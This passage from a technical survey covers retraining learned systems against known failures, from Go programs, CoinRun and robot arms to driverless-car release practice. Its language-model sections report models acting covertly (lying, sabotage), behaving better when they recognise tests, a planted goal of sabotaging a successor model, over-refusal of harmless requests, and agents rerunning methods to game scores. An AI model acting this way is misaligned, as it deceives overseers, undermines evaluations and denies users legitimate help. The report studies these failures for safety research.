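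### Training methods that reduce flips

In distillation, developers train the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs as well as the correct labels. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, does this most strongly where the old network was right. For each training example, the loss is

ordinary loss + (1 + 5*c*) × ½‖*z*_new − *z*_old‖²,

where *z* is the list of scores that a network gives to the possible answers, and *c* is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. On the ImageNet photographs, this reduced the flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only about 0.2 points. Simply giving more weight in ordinary training to the examples that the old network got right worked much less well. It left 5.72% of the ImageNet photographs flipped, and on another image collection it raised the flips from 7.77% to 11.07%.

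Distillation can also hold back improvement. In a test where the new network was larger and had more training data, ordinary training reduced the error rate from about 35% to 23.8%, while one form of focal distillation reduced it only to 28.6%. Distillation did lower the flips from 3.56% to 2.34%. The formula also pulls the robot's network towards the old output on bus frames, where the old output was to keep driving. Yan and colleagues tried removing this pull from every example the old network got wrong, but then 5.25% of the photographs still flipped. The engineer might do better by removing it only from the bus frames.

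An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so errors that only one of them makes tend to cancel out. When Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 networks with another, only 1.70% of the photographs flipped. Each decision takes about 16 times as much computation as with a single network, which is a serious drawback for a robot that must react within a fraction of a second. The version already on the road would also have to be an ensemble to get the same benefit. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a vote among five models reduced the average flips after a change of seed from 4.31% to 1.90%, compared with 2.99% for distillation, but distillation worked better when the new network was larger than the old one.

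Weight interpolation, the blending of old and new weights described earlier, adds no computation when the network is in use. Schumann and colleagues used it to reduce the flips in their three classifiers to 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.5%, while keeping accuracy within the margin of error of ordinary retraining. An engineer can also try different blends after training, whereas changing the strength of distillation means training again. But retraining has to start from the old weights, because blending the old network with one trained separately produced weights with low accuracy. Interpolation also didn't reduce flips when Schumann and colleagues added a new category of news article. The blended network flipped 3.6% of the articles, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining.

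New categories cause particular trouble because they compete with the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, try to preserve the margin, the gap between the score of the right category and the highest other score. During training, they add a constant to the scores of all new categories. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 5 for "dog", an old category, and 3 for "wolf", a new one. If the constant is 1, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, so training pushes harder to widen it. They remove the constant when the network is in use, which leaves the old categories with larger margins.

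The constant also makes the new categories too easy during training, so the network learns them less well. Ricci and colleagues compensate by distilling from both the old network and a new one trained in the ordinary way, which means training the new version twice. On ImageNet, flips fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the overall error rate stayed almost the same. The method would be better suited to a robot that has to recognise a new kind of vehicle than to one that already recognises buses but sets off too soon.

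A retrained model can have a low flip rate on one test and still get worse on another. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers built to withstand adversarial attacks. When a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, the attacks still newly succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of the images. In one such update, focal distillation on ordinary images reduced the ordinary flips from 3.34% to 1.20% and nearly halved the ordinary error rate, but it raised the share of images on which attacks newly succeeded from 6.30% to 26.10%. The paper's own method, which includes attacked images in the training, gave 2.30% for ordinary flips and 6.00% for newly successful attacks.

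They also prove a general result about training with a limit on the average loss for cases that the old version got right. With *n* such cases in the training data, the average loss on new cases of the same kind will, with high probability, exceed the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of cases halves the possible excess. This supports the general approach, but because the result only bounds an average, it does not guarantee that the new version will handle any particular scene correctly.

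### From test items to a moving robot

None of these studies tests a network that drives a car or moves a robot. The closest results are those described earlier for the prosthetic ankle and the underwater vehicle, where some cases were no longer safe, or no longer proven safe, after the controller changed. Only the vehicle result accounts for the situations that the controller's own actions lead to.

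The percentages from classifiers don't apply directly to driving. Every flip is an error of the new version, so the flip rate can't exceed that version's error rate. A robot that fails in one scene out of 1,000 can have a flip rate of at most 0.1%. The proportion of errors that are new may be a better guide. In the five updates in the table, about a sixth to a third of the new version's errors were ones the old version had not made. If something similar held for the robot, a good share of its remaining failures after retraining would be unfamiliar to the people who maintain it, but these studies can't show whether it does.

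A flip on a single camera frame may also have no effect on the street, because the robot sees many frames as it approaches a bus and can still stop in time if it misreads one. But one wrong steering command can take it somewhere its training data did not cover. The engineer therefore needs to compare whole encounters in a closed-loop simulator and record whether each version waited for the bus. She also needs to check what went wrong in each case, because the flip rate counts a needless stop the same as a missed pedestrian.

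Most of these experiments avoid the randomness that simulated traffic can add. Sheng and Lu, for example, made each model choose its most probable next token at every step, so that a repeated test would give the same answer. In a simulator with random traffic, the same robot may succeed in one run of a scene and fail in the next. If it succeeds 95% of the time in every scene, and the engineer runs each scene twice, about 4.75% of the scenes will succeed in the first run and fail in the second, although the robot has not changed. She can reduce this effect by giving the old and retrained versions identical traffic, or by running each scene many times with both and comparing success rates.

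## Experiments that retrain against a known failure

Comparing two versions scene by scene shows the engineer what retraining broke. To find out whether retraining removed the failure she meant to fix, she has to test the new version on cases of that failure that weren't used in training. Researchers have run such tests on game-playing programs, robots and language models. The repairs generally worked on the cases they were built for, but results on new cases varied widely.

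### A Go program that misjudges rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures opposing stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses each move using a neural network trained on games against itself and a search of possible future moves. How well it plays depends on the amount of search, measured in visits, and it is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

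*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable such a ring is, and the attacker captures the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs.

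In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the network against the attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, he started about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The retrained network stopped losing to the original attacker, so a replay test would have shown a complete repair.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the repaired network. Further training raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training, but another new attacker beat the version that followed.

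Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they trained a player over nine rounds. In each round, the player practised against the latest attacker until the player stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved player. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process small areas of the board. The attacker's win rate usually falls as the player searches more, so the table gives the player's search visits for each result.

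| Repaired player | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same new cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
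| Nine-round player | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round player | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round player | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer player | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked.

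The nine-round player lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already trained against, but new attackers kept finding other versions of the ring, with different sizes, positions, and stones inside. These differences are subtle to a human, who would find one version about as easy to defend against as another, but learning to handle one version helped the network much less with the next.

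The gift attack belongs to a different failure class. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack is not evidence that the cyclic repair failed, but a regression suite of ring positions would not have revealed it.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round player in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack against the unrepaired KataGo had carried over quickly to higher visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a player fully. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

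The new attackers show that the failure class remained even though the recorded attack no longer worked. An attacker's 65% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo would misjudge rings in ordinary play, because the attacker searches for positions that KataGo handles badly. The buses a delivery robot meets aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses, so its failure rate on new buses could be far lower.

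The researchers also tried a source patch on KataGo. An earlier attack had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game before it had secured its territory. The researchers added a hard-coded rule that forbids passing while KataGo still has a legal move outside its territory. This rule prevents early passing in every position, including ones that nobody has tested. It did not help with rings, and the patched version, playing without search, lost all six example games against the cyclic attacker shown in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

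*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a new network design, ResTNet, against the original study's cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues mention that a network mixing convolutional and transformer parts was more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable. Beating the original attacker would be weak evidence of a repair, since the retrained KataGo did that and then lost to new attackers.

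### A coin that was always in the same place

Varied training data worked much better in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on many levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned as much reward in training as going to the coin.

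They then trained more networks with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the network missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomizing more reduced it further. With 2% randomized, a network that always ran right would have missed the coin in at most 2% of all training levels. Pursuing the coin could therefore add only a little reward, but that was enough for the network to learn to do it.

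Coins were placed the same way in the test levels as in the varied training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by another group, replicated the experiment with a harder test. Its network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then reached coins throughout the level, so in this case the repair worked for positions outside the training range.

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they moved the cheese around within a region near that corner during training, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, varying 2% of the levels had helped a great deal, and the theory gave no way to predict whether so little variation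 would be enough.

These experiments prevented the failure in newly trained networks but did not remove it from a network that already had it. Removing it might be harder because such a network already receives nearly the full reward.

Success rates can also hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, a network trained with the coin on the right collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%. The trained network may just have been better at staying alive on its way right. The study also describes a second method, which kept learning in the new levels without access to the reward there and corrected its goal.

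The delivery robot's test needs a similar baseline. If traffic holds the robot up behind most signalling buses anyway, a robot that ignores the signal will seem to wait for them. The engineer can check how often such a robot would pass her test. If she suspects the new version stops only because the car ahead has stopped, the CoinRun result suggests that adding a small share of clips with a bus alone on the road might correct it. The maze result is a reason to test this before relying on it.

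### Robots retrained on their own attempts

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence retrained robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The company builds vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes, as in a variant of DAgger. A second network then learns to predict a value *V* for each moment, which is minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the attempt fails. The developers use it to calculate each action's advantage, which compares what happened over the next *N* steps with what the network had predicted:

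*A* = (reward over *N* steps) + *V*(after *N* steps) − *V*(now).

Each step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the second network predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot made more progress than expected. The developers label an action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold or if it is a human correction, and as negative otherwise. They retrain the controller on all the data, including the failed attempts, and then run it with the label set to positive.

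One experiment by Amin and colleagues targeted a single failure. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the old controller often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that retraining can eliminate most occurrences of a known failure. But the robot was trained and tested on the same shirt in the same starting position, and they report no results for this repair with other shirts or positions.

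In other experiments, on more varied tasks, retraining on the robot's own attempts roughly halved the failure rates for making espresso and for a laundry task. The laundry task included 11 kinds of item, but its failure rate was measured on button-up shirts. The robot also folded unfamiliar items in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is encouraging for its general skill, but it doesn't test the collar repair.

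For box assembly, each of two rounds consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but after the second it completed twice the original number. An engineer who stopped after one round might have wrongly concluded that the data were useless. By the end, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labelling it.

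The training method mattered as well as the data. On a simpler laundry task, two other methods given the same data produced little or no improvement over the starting controller. Amin and colleagues also describe limits to human corrections: taking over disrupts the attempt, intervention quality varies even among experts, and corrections are better at fixing large mistakes than at improving details such as speed.

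*Boosting Robotic Manipulation Generalization with Minimal Costly Data* (2025) compares robot-arm controllers trained with and without extra data for the stage of the task in which the arm locates and approaches its target. From random starting positions, the extra data raised the success rate from 8% to 53%. In zero-shot tests, which used cases outside the training data, the rate rose from 6% to 40%. When the arm started near the target, the zero-shot rate hardly changed (66% to 68%), which fits the idea that the data mainly improved the approach.

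The errors changed too. Choosing the wrong target was one of the most common failures without the extra data, at 42.6%, but became rare with it. The main remaining causes of dropped or missed objects were reaching for the object at a bad angle and gripping it too shallowly. Similarly, the delivery robot might learn to detect every signal and still set off too soon.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) deliberately tracks such changes, recording which failures remain after each intervention. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot benchmark, counted 1,324 failed grasps for one controller and 1,132 fine-control errors for another. To collect data for a repair, it recommends starting new demonstrations from the states where attempts broke down and from slightly altered versions of them. It has not tested this as a repair, but the altered states would supply variation that the T-shirt experiment lacked.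 According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, robotics researchers frequently discard failed attempts or label them only roughly. Teams that do this lose data they could use to make a repair and check it.

### Language models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint project with OpenAI on scheming in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and operating software. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging a task.

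Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deception, using a narrow set of situations in which a model had an incentive to break rules secretly. They then ran 26 evaluations with other kinds of misconduct and other settings, from software engineering to strategic games. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Few other repairs described here carried over so well to such different cases, although some serious misbehaviour remained.

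However, the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. The share of samples in which o3 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. By changing o3's reasoning about evaluation, the researchers established that such reasoning makes covert actions less likely. Part of the measured improvement might therefore occur only in tests.

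A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 1%. If the only effect of retraining is that it now recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, while the rate in real use stays at 2%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise.

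Explicit mentions of a test are too rare to explain all of the improvement in o3. If the figures cover the same samples, and every sample that mentions a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, recognition accounts for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives up to 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, so these limits apply only to written recognition. Apollo Research adds that the models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes acted covertly even after guessing it correctly.

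The problem also occurs in other kinds of training. During a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In July 2026, Apollo Research summarised a newer paper that found the reinforcement learning used for production models makes them seek reward more. That finding again raises the question of whether visible misbehaviour in later models is declining because the models have improved or because they do what they believe a grader rewards.

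A driving network can cause a similar problem without reasoning about tests. If simulated bus signals look slightly brighter than real ones, the network may stop for every signal in the simulator and miss some on the street. In either case, the engineer needs some tests that the controller cannot distinguish from normal operation.

The researchers also planted a failure so that they would know exactly what to remove. They trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further adversarial testing found cases in which the model still pursued it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist the anti-scheming training, and doing so might have made the goal harder to suppress.

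Later training can also weaken a repair. When the researchers trained the repaired o4-mini further on capabilities such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 8.7%, but a developer who tested only right after the repair would have missed the increase.

### Ten failures in small language models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents had repaired ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and compliance with harmful requests. They worked in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The agents, based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, used each to train a small open model for about half an hour, and planned the next attempt from the test scores. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had earlier reported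 in *A3* (2026) that an automated agent reduced several such failures.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, without seeing the test examples. The score for a benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares, so a method that failed to improve the score on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

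For all ten failures, the method with the best overall score also did better than the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never used. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, they reduced the target behaviour in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues then tested how much the variety of benchmarks mattered. One team of agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and the model got worse on a third (−11.9%). Three more teams each used a single benchmark for harmful requests. All three improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not used was close to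 zero.

Using only one benchmark also made the models more likely to refuse requests of every kind. For one of these teams, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on average, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. One model avoided the failure by refusing almost everything, and answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Even the broader repairs often left much of the failure in place. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap on the benchmarks it was optimised for. For deception, Anthropic reports that 85% of the gap was closed. But when an auditing model scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The score for prompt injection fell much more, from 8.7 to 2.1. The audits and the benchmarks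 measure different things, so the engineer should not rely on only one of them.

Repairing each of the ten failures also lowered scores for following instructions, in some cases by about 12 points. The checks used only a few hundred test items, so they could miss losses of that size.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. An engineer who retrains until a version passes relies on luck in the same way.

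A separate experiment tested whether an agent could repair a slightly more capable model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test. They had used the same kind of simulated conversation to choose the method, so the 65% is weaker evidence about new cases than the results on benchmarks that played no part in that choice. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

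### When the repairs carried over to new cases

The prompt-injection and harmful-request experiments give the clearest evidence about what makes a repair work in new situations. Agents of the same kind produced methods that worked on unfamiliar benchmarks when they had to improve several benchmarks at once, but mostly failed when they had only one. CoinRun supports the same conclusion, since moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. In both cases, the variation in training made a narrow solution less rewarding. The anti-scheming result is harder to explain this way because its training situations covered a narrow range. The written rules may have helped the models apply what they learned to other situations, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the models recognizing that they were being tested.

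The Go experiments suggest that retraining on varied examples may not be enough when someone is looking for failures. Wu kept adding new ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues trained against nine successive attackers, yet new attackers still found rings that the networks misjudged. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because playing only against itself gives a network little incentive to explore unusual positions. The other repairs may also look better only because nobody searched as hard for their remaining failures.

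The engineer can use both kinds of test. Before retraining, she could set aside all clips of one model of bus, or all clips from one town, and train on the rest. If the new version handles the clips she set aside, it has learned something that applies beyond the buses it trained on. She could then have a program vary the position, lighting and traffic in a simulator to look for a signalling bus that the robot still passes. If the program finds one, the repair is incomplete. She should then keep some of the variations it found out of the next round of training so that she can test the next version on them.

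## How developers collect data, rerun failures and release updates

Companies that run learned controllers on public roads follow much the same steps as the engineer with her delivery robot. They find a failure, collect similar scenes, retrain, test the new version in simulation and release it gradually. Outsiders know about this work from company publications, remarks by executives and engineers, and interviews with anonymous practitioners. The companies describe their procedures but publish few results that others can check. The interviewees say more about what goes wrong, but researchers can't verify their accounts.

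The interview studies are small. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, only two of whom worked on autonomous vehicles. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at ten autonomous-driving companies, then surveyed 100 people in the field, 54 of them at research institutes. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, recruiting seven of them through their own contacts.

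### Finding a failure and more scenes like it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its training cycle in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A model called the Critic scans fleet recordings and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates a better manoeuvre for each flagged event and adds it to the training data for the Driver, its learned controller. Waymo runs the retrained Driver in its Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that riders and local communities report problems, and that automatic tools label the extracted recordings.

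Waymo adapted the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so the Critic may miss the same stop signals as the Driver. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, but it also warns that a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework". The company also uses the Critic and the Simulator to reward and penalise the Driver during training, so the Driver may learn behaviour that the Critic rewards without driving better. Complaints from people on the street are valuable because they don't depend on the model.

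Tesla also uses people to find failures. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance-industry publication, reported that hundreds of workers in a Utah office review video from cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software. They label good and bad driving and pass problems on to engineers. The report draws on interviews with nine former labellers and a former Tesla engineer.

Once a team has found a failure, it looks for more cases like it. At one small language-processing company in Shankar and colleagues' study, three people met every week to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar data. Ten of the 18 engineers in the study described adding failures from live use to their test sets, although an example is no longer fresh evidence once the model has been retrained on it. A manager at a large autonomous-vehicle company said that average scores had not been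 enough, and that the team had to choose scenes of particular interest, such as roundabouts and encounters with cyclists, and test the model on those.

The other autonomous-vehicle engineer hesitated to call this work debugging, saying that the remedy for a model that does badly on one group of cases is more like "sampling the world for more data". A programmer who patches source code looks for the mechanism behind a failure, whereas an engineer who collects more data assumes that the model has seen too few examples. That assumption can be wrong. Four interviewees mentioned bugs in which someone had accidentally swapped the labels, and in one case a colleague found the bug only by reading the code. Collecting more clips would not have corrected it, and tests would probably have missed it because it would have lowered the accuracy only slightly.

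Labelling also takes a lot of work. Developers told Lou and colleagues that they had to cut and label road recordings by hand before they could replay them or use them to test a network. In the survey, 68% of respondents rated better labelling tools as important or very important, a higher share than for any other need.

### When human drivers rarely do the right thing

Searching a fleet's recordings helps only if they contain the right behaviour. This matters especially for end-to-end networks, which turn camera images into driving commands without hand-written rules in between. Tesla moved to this design with version 12 of Full Self-Driving. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the design at a research conference in October 2025. According to KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving* (2025), a news report on the talk, the approach relies on large amounts of driving data and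 on simulation by neural networks.

A network that copies people will also copy their bad habits. At a demonstration of version 12 in 2023, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at stop signs, InsideEVs reported. During the drive, the car slowed at one stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had trained the system artificially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

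Musk's remark doesn't establish that Tesla had to search for examples of full stops, though people sometimes retell it that way. Engineers could have searched for the rare full stops, given them extra weight in training, or staged new ones. If the 0.5% figure is right, finding 10,000 full stops would mean searching about two million recorded approaches. The 0.5% also depends on what counts as stopping, for example how long the wheels must stay still. In a hand-written controller, a programmer could require in a line or two of code that the speed reach zero before the stop line.

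Musk has also said that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, and that validation now limits progress more than computing power does, according to Teslarati. He gave this estimate in reply to an investor discussion, and it is not a published measurement. When useful recordings are too scarce, developers can stage the scene, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin.

### Rerunning the recorded scene

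The obvious way to test a retrained network is to run it on the recording of the failure. In Lou and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents used simulation, and 55% agreed that replaying recorded sensor data and vehicle commands is useful for testing a new release. A replay is enough to answer some questions. For example, if the robot missed the bus signal, the engineer can feed the recorded images to the new network and see whether it detects the signal.

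Once the new version acts differently from the old one, the recorded images no longer match its position, and the recorded traffic doesn't react to it. Suppose the old robot passed the bus at a steady 5 metres per second, with a van following 6 metres behind at the same speed. If the new version brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it is 2 metres behind the old robot's position after two seconds and 6 metres behind after about 3.5 seconds, when the recorded van reaches it. The replay shows a collision, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

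The engineer could ignore such collisions, but then she might also miss a robot that really does brake too sharply. Replay can also hide a real collision. If a recorded car slowed down to let the old robot through, it will slow down again in the replay, even if the new robot's behavior would have made the driver accelerate. Waymo calls replay insufficient on its own for this reason, and compares it to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to the car.

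### Simulated traffic and simulated images

In a closed-loop simulator, the other road users respond to the robot. Waymo says that traffic in its simulator reacts naturally when the Waymo Driver swerves or brakes, but its posts include no measurements of how closely these reactions match those of real drivers. For example, if a simulated driver travelling at 10 metres per second reacts in half a second, it covers 5 metres before braking, while a real driver who takes a second and a half covers 15. A robot that sets off too close to oncoming traffic could therefore pass every simulated test and still cause a crash.

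Simulated images also have to be realistic. A practitioner told Song and colleagues that engineers can often test a rule-based system with a simplified list of objects and positions, while newer learned systems depend on full sensor data. To test the robot, the simulator therefore has to render the bus, its lights and the glare on the camera. Interviewees said that simulators still reproduce reflections, materials and shadows imperfectly. A simulator may be good enough to test whether the robot waits after detecting a signal, but not whether it detects the signal in low sun.

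Developers can rebuild a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene and move the camera through it. NVIDIA, which develops driving simulators, notes that such reconstructions are limited by the data originally captured. In a newer approach, a neural network generates the images. Waymo can change the weather and time of day in a recorded scene with a written prompt, and the resulting camera and laser data are entirely synthetic. The engineer could use such a tool to show her robot the same bus at noon, at dusk and in rain, but the generated signals may be easier to see than real ones.

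One practitioner warned Song and colleagues that automatically generated critical scenes can be unlike anything in real traffic. None of the nine practitioners described an established way to tell when a set of scenes is realistic or complete enough. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a carmaker about testing, and they raised a similar problem. The practitioners identified 12 challenges and considered the most critical to be how to test end-to-end systems and how to make that testing complete.

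### Different results from the same test

A simulator can give different results even when an engineer repeats a scene with the same controller and traffic settings. The simulator and the controller often run as separate programs, so a command may arrive one frame late if the computer is busy. At 20 frames per second, a robot moving at 5 metres per second travels another 25 centimetres in that time. Processors that work in parallel may also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes how they round the result. The difference is usually tiny, but it can move a signal score from 0.7999 to 0.8001, which is enough to trigger a guard with a threshold of 0.8.

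The engineer can make the simulator wait for the controller at every step. This removes the timing differences, but it also removes delays that occur on a real robot. Lou and colleagues found that developers pay less attention to delays in simulation because the simulated environment has no hardware delay.

How often such variation changes a test result depends on the simulator. Intermittent failures are a familiar problem in the industry. A tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and nobody they interviewed had an effective general solution. The engineer should therefore run the old version several times before she tests the new one. If the old robot passes the bus in only one out of ten reruns, an unrepaired version would show no failure in a single replay 90% of the time. She would need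 29 reruns without a failure to bring that chance below 5%, assuming that the runs are independent.

She also has to test the version that will run on the robot. Developers often compress a network to fit on a vehicle's computer, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees said that models can behave differently after this conversion, so teams repeat the simulation tests. Waymo trains large models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them and uses the smaller ones on the road. The smaller model may not wait for every bus, even if the large one does.

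### Running silently, then releasing in stages

Before a new version takes control, developers can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and produces outputs but the old version still makes the decisions. An engineer at a cybersecurity company told Shankar and colleagues that his or her team records and compares both models' results. The delivery robot's engineer could count how often the new network would have braked for a bus that the old one passed. The images would show real buses in real light, which avoids the problems with simulated images.

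Shadow mode has the same weakness as a replay, because the silent version's actions have no effect. Shankar and colleagues point out that it can't evaluate products such as recommender systems, where users respond to what the model shows them. Driving involves similar feedback. If the silent version would have stopped in a dangerous place, developers can't see how the traffic would have responded. The first disagreement between the two versions is informative, but after that the silent version is tested only in the situations that the old one gets into.

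Developers next let the new version take control on a small scale. Ten of the 18 engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described releasing models in stages, and one of Song and colleagues' interviewees described release phases with mileage targets. Another said it was difficult to know how many miles were enough.

A staged release limits the harm from a bad update, but it produces evidence slowly. Suppose the engineer's fleet meets 10,000 signalling buses a week, and she installs the new version on 2% of the robots. Those robots meet about 200 buses in the first week. If the repair did nothing and the failure rate is still 1 in 2,000, they have a 90% chance of finishing the week without a failure. A first week without failures is therefore mainly evidence against a sudden, large regression. At this pace, the 6,000 encounters she needs would take 30 weeks.

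If something goes wrong, developers can return to an earlier version, and several of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees kept old models ready for this. For the robot, going back would also bring back the original failure. Some teams add a written rule instead. The developers of a customer-support chatbot found that it sometimes made up opening hours, so they wrote a filter that blocked any suggested reply containing a time. They considered such filters more effective than retraining the model to say the right thing. A similar rule on a delivery robot would also need a safe action to fall back on.

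### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describes the twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a version is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the same analysis applies to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and vehicles.

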